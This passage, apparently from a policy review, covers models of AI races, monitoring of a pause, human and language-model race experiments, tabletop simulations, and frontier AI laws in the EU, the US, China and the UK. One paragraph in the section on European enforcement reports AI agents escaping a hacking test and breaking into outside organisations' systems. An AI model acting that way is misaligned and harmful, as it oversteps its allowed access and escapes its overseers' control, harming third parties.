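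But if a country tries a breakout at this level of monitoring, it has a 68% chance of success. The monitoring deters only a government whose payoffs are close to those in the game. A government that cares more about control, or worries less about catastrophe, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take an m of about 0.19, at a cost of 5.2 to each country, more than three times what either gains from cooperating.

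That gain limits how much monitoring the countries will accept. Cooperation is worth 2.5 − 27m after paying for monitoring, and a country agrees only if this is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. With η for the cost per unit of monitoring, here 27, the limit is

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

If one country gains less from the agreement than the other, or pays more for monitoring, that country's limit applies to both. Even at this limit, a breakout with a 12-month window succeeds about half the time.

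Monitoring can both deter a breakout and win the countries' consent only if ξ/w is at most 0.0556, so the window w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, monitoring that would deter a breakout places a greater burden on the countries than they will accept.

### How the window shrinks during a pause

The follower's catch-up time determines the response window, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A secret programme that begins in month 24 therefore starts with the same capability as one that begins in month 0, but with 16 times the compute. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, the follower's own research is four times as fast. Diffusion from the leader does not speed up, so the window shrinks by only about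 half.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. The visible gap between their best models is still the same as on the first day, so it is a poor guide to how much time either side has to respond.

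Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the minimum window to 3.45 months and lets the agreement last until month 31.8. By then cost no longer matters, because the planned 36-month pause would end and the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the minimum window is 13.79 months and the agreement cannot start. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, or if the response is immediate but compute doubles every three months.

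Gan intends the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause. An agreement that long would need much cheaper monitoring or terms that make the window shrink more slowly. A limit on new chips would be an obvious term to include, but the model takes compute growth as given.

### Near-equal rivals

The follower in the main example depends mostly on diffusion, which fades as the follower catches up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but it would fail within a year because the window would fall to 2.4 months by month 12.

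If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating if any lead is decisive. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if a lead must equal a year of full-speed progress to be decisive, but it can't start if six months of progress is enough.

The countries may also expect different results from a race. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the agreement lasts until month 10.8, and at 60% it lasts only until month 2.9. The follower has less to gain from an agreement that preserves its inferior position, so it is more tempted to cheat. Export controls on chips might therefore have mixed effects, lengthening the response window by slowing the follower but also making it less willing to agree. *The IAEA Solution* models one way to compensate the follower, a self-enforcing pact in which the follower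 gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The size of the gap between the rivals partly determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

### Adding safety research to the agreement

An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and have inspectors check this along with the pause. Gan assumes that the follower stops matching the leader's safety work if the agreement breaks down, so the requirement makes only cooperation safer and does not slow a secret advance.

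In the simulations, matched safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% chance of catastrophe gives 6.8% and raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A country then gains less by cheating and loses more if caught, so both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The minimum window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than it would without the research if that cost rises by less than 27%.

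### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. In the game, findings are always true and public, so there are no false alarms and neither side can dispute the evidence. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the military secrets that inspections might expose.

Both countries racing remains an equilibrium even after they have agreed to pause and paid. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too. If it keeps the pause, it gets 1.0 when monitoring detects the cheating in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, so it does worse on average.

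The game also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's paused AI. In the simulation behind it, a follower could cheat from the first day, overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, and still lose the race. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to copy, and the original leader would restart and finish first. The monitoring requirement therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for coercion or sabotage.

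The most serious problem is that the threat to restart the race may not be believable. In the game, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in the simulations the chance is 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to race, so its threat would be empty and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and when Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, an agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9 months therefore depend on a race being dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that nobody would restart one.

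### When rivals hold back without a treaty

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would slow down without an enforceable agreement. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and the risk generally grows with the gap. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

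Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing only as fast as safety advances. Which of them can last depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

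| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, even allowing for disaster |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both do better by pacing, but a firm that slows down beside a rival that always races loses ground |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

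The middle case resembles the stag hunt, since each firm will hold back only if it believes the other will too. In the last case, the danger comes only from the more capable firm, so a leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. This contradicts the RAND model, in which a firm never benefits from holding back alone.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising the speed of safety research, g, from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. A government could encourage restraint by funding safety research, even without limiting anyone's development.

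Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that its rival can't see the model until then. A firm can now race for that whole period before its rival reacts. In the middle case, provided the risk never rises too high, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is below a limit that depends on the danger. With the numbers above and a constant risk, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples that limit. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can remain an equilibrium with any delay. Racing also remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

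This is an argument for making developers disclose what their internal models can do. But the assumption in this version that internal models pose no danger until the firm deploys them is questionable, because a model could cause serious harm from inside the company that built it.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms that lose only their profits in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society, as governments presumably do. However, advancing together makes both firms richer in the model, while two governments that care mainly about relative power may see no such shared benefit.

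### How quickly news travels

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, examines the speed of monitoring directly. Two firms race until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Monitoring in this model therefore reveals a rival's restraint, rather than its cheating as in Gan's game.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival races on and the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. It can't be an equilibrium if each firm immediately sees the other stop and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. In the paper's main numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. If a period is a year, almost any monitoring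 would be fast enough, but the example has a 63% chance of disaster in each period of racing, which makes stopping very attractive.

When the firms get news of each other faster, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they tend to go further than they would with perfect monitoring. If monitoring is fast and certain conditions hold, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

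Faster monitoring can also backfire when each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops racing. The two firms could plan to stop on the same day, but each could also keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the example, when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, the two can stop together if the average delay is 3 periods, but not if it is 1 period. Once the delay falls to about 0.56 periods, a rational firm will stop first because it expects a rational rival to follow quickly. The problem arises in the example only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12%, so it requires extreme distrust.

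### Whether seeing a rival's capabilities makes a race worse

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports a more general warning against transparency. If two teams are bitter enemies and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking (μ = 2), the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes large risks only if its own is low, so a careless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams.

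Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this model to races between states in which luck also matters. If a state's score (capability minus safety) is ahead by G, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−DG)),

where D is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% when D is 1, 77% when D is 6, and 98% when D is 20.

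Revealing both states' capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover a large gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, the first effect is stronger when D, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and the second is stronger above 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting back on safety gains little even in a close race, so states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts less, because it may still fear that it is behind. The original warning about revealing capabilities therefore holds only for decisive races.

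Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War examples. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite. The United States, which was close behind, sped up its delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the danger came from secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These examples show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model because the researchers selected them to fit it.

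The two sides of the transparency debate mostly model different kinds of information.

| Model | What a country, team or firm can see | When it can see it | How it can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own capability, or everyone's | Before a single choice of safety level | It can't respond to the rival's choice |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its own capability, or both states' | Before a single choice of safety level | It can't respond to the rival's choice |
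| Gan | A secret advance that breaks an agreement | During the pause, if monitoring finds it | It can restart development |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The capability of the rival's deployed models | After a fixed delay | It can change speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | That the rival has stopped | After a random delay | It can stop too |

These results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In the two models in which transparency can increase danger, capabilities are fixed, there is no agreement to keep, and neither side can react to what the other does. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In the other three models, information helps because a country or firm can make its restraint depend on its rival's.

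In practice, it is hard to verify compliance without also revealing capability. An inspector who counts chips and reads training records to verify a pause also learns how capable the other country is. If the agreement later collapses, two near-equal rivals will know how close they are, which is the most dangerous situation in the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu. A monitoring system that confirmed compliance while revealing little about capability would avoid much of this danger.

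The timing of disclosure also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states in a race probably see it as more decisive once they expect rapid progress and know what they have to build. Publishing capabilities could therefore be calming early in a race but dangerous near the end, so a government that wants both restraint and openness has reason to start sharing information before either side thinks it is close to winning.

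## Experiments and simulation games

The results of the models above depend on how competitors react to danger and to each other. Researchers have studied these reactions by paying people to play a simple AI race game, giving the same game to language models, and asking groups to act out a race between the United States and China.

### An AI race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the experiment with people online. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later had language models play by the same rules.

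Each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. They also earn 1 point each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6. A race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who has gone furthest then wins 100 points, or both get 50 if they tie.

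Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all their points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. If both companies are always safe, they tie on 5 steps and get 55 points each. Now suppose Company A is unsafe in round 1 only, while Company B is always safe.

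| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 | 5 |
| Points from the rounds | 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 | 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 |
| Prize | 100 | 0 |
| Chance of a setback | 60% × 1/5 = 12% | 0 |
| Expected total | 0.88 × 106.4 = 93.6 | 4.6 |

A single unsafe move raises A's expected total from 55 to 93.6. But if B replies with an unsafe move in round 2, they tie on 5.5 steps, each with a 12% setback risk, and each expects 49.3, which is less than if neither had made one. The threat of a reply therefore deters A only if B has time to carry it out. If A waits until round 5 to make its unsafe move, there is a 20% chance that the race ends before B can respond. The time available to respond matters in the same way in Gan's model of a pause.

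### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The table shows how often people chose unsafe development after the first round, next to the payoffs for an average race of nine rounds. It also gives the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that do well, as in Han and colleagues' original model.

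| Maximum setback risk | Expected points each if both are always safe | Expected points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players do far better if both are safe, yet people were unsafe more than half the time. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The evolutionary model predicts that unsafe behaviour collapses between those two levels. It comes close to the human results only if imitation is much more random. Thresholds like those in Han and colleagues' original model, above which developers become safe without a rule, therefore look much too sharp to describe real people.

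The higher figure at 10% risk is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the other results and ran all three treatments on different dates, so they did not randomly assign people to risk levels. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference in results is not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age and sex.

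The setback works like a liability rule that takes everything from a winner with a bad safety record. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut the expected value of racing together by three quarters but did not change behaviour, which suggests that stiffer penalties alone may not slow developers down. However, the whole prize was worth £2, and a company facing bankruptcy would presumably weigh the risk more carefully.

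### Copying the rival and falling behind

Participants paid more attention to each other than to the risk. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This supports models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, and counts against simulations in which the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does. Part of the pattern may come from some pairs being more inclined to take risks from the start. Allowing for differences between pairs weakens the link, which then just misses statistical significance.

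The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often only if both players had been safe in the previous round, and this result is significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. If the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate is that being behind made unsafe choices less frequent. The search for these patterns began only after the original predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

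The rules also protect players who take risks while behind, because the loser can't suffer a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is safe in round 1 and then unsafe for eight rounds against a rival who is always unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. Finishing level would earn only 6.8 points on average. A country that loses a race to build dangerous AI would have no such protection if the winner's system caused a global catastrophe. The experiment therefore leaves out the danger to everyone, which is the basis for most of the argument for regulating the international race.

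Fernández Domingos and Han did not test regulation, binding commitments or different levels of monitoring, which they leave to future work. All players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, which is better information than any government has about a foreign AI programme, yet most choices were unsafe. This fits the argument that monitoring does little without an agreement to enforce. But no group played without this information, so it is impossible to tell whether it made players' choices more or less safe.

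### Language models in the same race

Researchers could cheaply simulate thousands of races with and without a regulator if language models played like people. Pham and colleagues compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. People played unsafely 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

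Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. People showed all eleven of the common patterns of play identified in the races, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 reacted to risk much more sharply than people did, making the unsafe choice in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely 54% of the time, almost the same rate as people. But the rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, and it did little to predict the model's. A simulated treaty that relied on rewarding reciprocity could therefore fail with GPT-5.4-nano and still work with people, or the reverse.

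The instructions given to the models matter even more. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models as anywhere from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble in a separate task was almost unrelated to how they played. Someone who uses language models to predict how China would respond to an American pause could therefore get almost any answer by changing how the prompt describes China's leaders.

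It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. The seven models in the main comparison may do better.

*GT-HarmBench* tests ways of changing the game, although its dilemmas last for a single round. The 15 models failed to make the best choice for the group in 39% of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus made that choice 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Interventions improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. This suggests that outside institutions can change how AI agents treat each other, but mediating between two governments is much harder.

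### Acting out the race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. The teams race towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In each turn, which represents two years, every team picks two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or blockading a port, and divides up its AI research. Teams can keep their policy actions and research choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

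Most games had 8 to 12 players, though five at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. The others were for groups such as AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university classes. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain and none in China, and most players came from Europe or the United States. The behaviour of "China" in these games therefore mostly reflects how Westerners think China would act.

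The race usually began between companies, which told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. Blocs then formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company tended to act as one team from the start, while American companies often hid things from Washington and partnered with it only late in the game. Teams constantly stole each other's research, and several often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. This looks more like the models with strong diffusion than a race decided by one early lead.

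In the game, governments mostly regulated in response to problems that AI had already caused, and by then the companies had moved on. But the designers built the game so companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they limited each government to two actions per turn. These rules partly explain why regulators fell behind. In 2023 the designers added a set of AI policies for players to develop, which would have made the game a better test of regulation, but the paper leaves out the games that used these policies.

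### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report agreements to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly in only a "few games" and give no count. The United States and China often began to negotiate near the end of a game, when one side was about to win, and these hurried talks usually failed. When they did produce a deal, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting sometimes followed. A change of party in the US presidency could also undo earlier agreements.

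After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can secretly ask each one whether it will comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheats. The facilitator makes cheating harder if the teams put more effort into verification. Because this effect is built into the rules, the game can't test whether verification works. It can still show whether players are willing to put effort into verification, and they generally weren't. They rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, even though secret research was common.

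The facilitators believe the best outcomes came from teams that recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed treaties with strong verification. They also came to see it as essential to promise that both political systems would survive, whoever built advanced AI first. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar argument. But good outcomes in the game depend partly on a safety roll whose odds the facilitator judges, so the results reflect the designers' beliefs about what makes AI safe.

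All of these observations come from three facilitators who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They discussed their experiences with each other over the years, so their agreement counts for less than that of three independent observers. Nobody randomly assigned groups to play with or without a treaty, so teams that signed one may have been more cooperative to begin with. To test verification, researchers would need to run the same scenario many times and randomly vary how likely inspectors are to catch cheating.

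In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that had built the most advanced AI a chance to delay using it for safety reasons, and no team took it. This result is harder to attribute to the games' rules. Many of these players already knew about the risks from AI and had spent the game discussing them. Players have little to lose from a simulated catastrophe, so real leaders might be more careful. Still, the result casts some doubt on the prediction by Roussel and colleagues that a frontrunner with a comfortable lead might pause on its own.

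In "quite a few" of the games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a response that most of the models leave out. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating can only restart its own research, but if it expects to lose the resumed race, it may prefer sabotage or war. Good monitoring would then give it earlier warning of when to attack, unless the agreement also gave it reason to think it could safely come second.

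## Evidence from laws in force

Real developers, unlike the players in these games, already have to obey AI laws. Most of these laws are recent, and the European Union gained its strongest powers only in August 2026. There is therefore good evidence of what governments demand from frontier developers, but much less evidence of what effects those demands have had.

### What frontier developers must do

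The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to evaluate these models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists the other duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign the code and that Meta had refused. Anthropic also signed the code.

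These duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares eight jurisdictions as of 15 August 2026 and reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal agencies use their existing powers and voluntary standards, while the states supply many of the binding rules. A leading example for frontier developers is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

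China regulates generative AI services that companies offer to the public. Abiri describes the main duties under its July 2023 measures as algorithm filings, security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". Britain relies on existing sector regulators. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access.

| | European Union | United States | China | United Kingdom |
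|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it | No general federal duty; California requires a published safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | File the algorithm and complete a security assessment | No duty specific to frontier AI |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report illegal content to the authorities | No duty specific to frontier AI |
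| Outside checks | The Commission can demand access and evaluate a model | California requires no audit; federal testing is voluntary | Regulators screen services before public release | Voluntary testing |
| Penalties | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | California: up to $1 million per violation | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under other laws | None specific to frontier AI |
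| State testing body | AI Office, with a scientific panel | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberspace Administration, through its filing system | AI Security Institute |

Maximum penalties differ greatly between the EU and California. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the EU maximum for general-purpose models as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be negligible for such a company. Han and colleagues' model suggests that even the European fine may not deter a developer that is close to winning the race.

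Losing access to the European market might deter a developer. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes recall as the Act's strongest measure. After a recall, a developer would lose its European customers but could still use the model elsewhere.

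A government's legal powers over AI are a poor guide to its capacity to test AI models. The British government gave the body that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in start-up funding in 2023, although the body had no frontier AI law to enforce. Congress gave its American counterpart, which then had a different name, up to $10 million for 2024. The EU has the broadest powers of the three, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

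### The first test of the European powers

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests to developers of systemic-risk models included additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

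In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded details about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. By October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a sanction.

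It may not have the authority to do so. The Act covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the question.

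This exclusion matters for the race because a developer can use a new model to speed up its own research long before selling it. A law triggered by release gives regulators little information about that period, which may be when a lead grows fastest. California's SB 53 does better, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But its definition of a reportable incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify.

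### Why the rules differ

Part of the explanation is which companies bear the burden. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so strict rules in the US or China burden companies that the country's own government wants to win. Much of the burden of EU rules falls on foreign companies. European industry still has influence, though. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say in *AI regulation* that European companies used the fear of international competition to make the AI Act friendlier to them.

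Countries also differ in their legal habits. The AI Act resembles European product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to check certain products before selling them. Britain has left AI to regulators that already knew their industries, and the United States often lets states act before Congress does. Political control explains China's emphasis on content, an emphasis that remained when the government relaxed its draft rules in 2023.

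Governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is, though these beliefs can change quickly. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and security and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, although the technology had hardly changed. A foreign government that sees American rules reversed after an election has reason to doubt that American restraint would last.

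Differences between countries' rules have some advantages. A government can try a rule and let others learn from it, as California's experience with incident reports could inform a federal law. Governments learn more this way about a rule's burden on companies than about its effect on safety, because companies notice delays immediately, while a rule that prevents one rare catastrophe may have no visible effect. Countries can also adapt rules to local preferences on matters such as speech and privacy. Local preferences are a weak reason for different rules on biological weapons or runaway AI agents, since people in every country want protection from those.

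A better argument for having several regimes is that any one regulator may fail. If the AI Office is understaffed or a court rejects its view of the July incidents, California still receives reports about internal use. If Congress overrode California's law, the European duties would remain. A single global regime would be more dangerous if it rested on a mistaken definition.

The costs of complying with different jurisdictions' laws depend on how much the rules conflict. Lancieri and colleagues identify three costs: companies must work out what each law requires, adapt their products, and sometimes run separate regional services that are worth less to users. When laws require a frontier developer to test a model, it can largely avoid adapting the product or running separate services, because the same test results can satisfy regulators in both the EU and California. It can't avoid these costs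 when China requires a model to conform to the Communist Party's values and customers elsewhere want the model to answer freely.

### Measured effects of data-protection law

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, for much longer than any AI law. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares investment in European and American technology ventures before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals per week fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. But the study covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would enforce the law.

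Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store. Half as many new apps arrived in the following quarters. Because the store is global, it is hard to find similar apps that the law did not affect, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would be with a clean control group.

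The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri uses, does not deny that such laws impose costs, but she argues that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Her argument is compatible with the GDPR studies, because a law can reduce investment in the year it takes effect without explaining a gap that existed long before.

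We can infer little about frontier AI from these numbers, because GDPR applies to vast numbers of businesses, many of which make so little money that a modest legal bill can close them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the developers of systemic-risk models as a "small number of providers". They also have far more money. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. For a model that costs $100 million to train, €400,000 is about 0.5% of the training cost, while 17% would be $17 million. A leading developer could afford either, though the second could matter to a smaller challenger.

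The GDPR evidence applies better to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Thousands of small companies make or use these systems. If the rules drive many of them out of the market, Europe may use less AI, but the ranking of the leading American and Chinese developers would probably stay the same.

The AI Act's effect on investment will also be difficult to measure. Investors knew the content of the law years before the Commission could enforce it, so comparing investment before and after enforcement would not isolate the law's effect. A comparison with the United States would have to separate the Act's effect from an American investment boom that had many other causes.

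### Blocks and delayed launches

In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Because the order was sudden and applied to one country, its effects are easier to isolate than those of most laws. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. More people also began using tools to bypass internet blocks.

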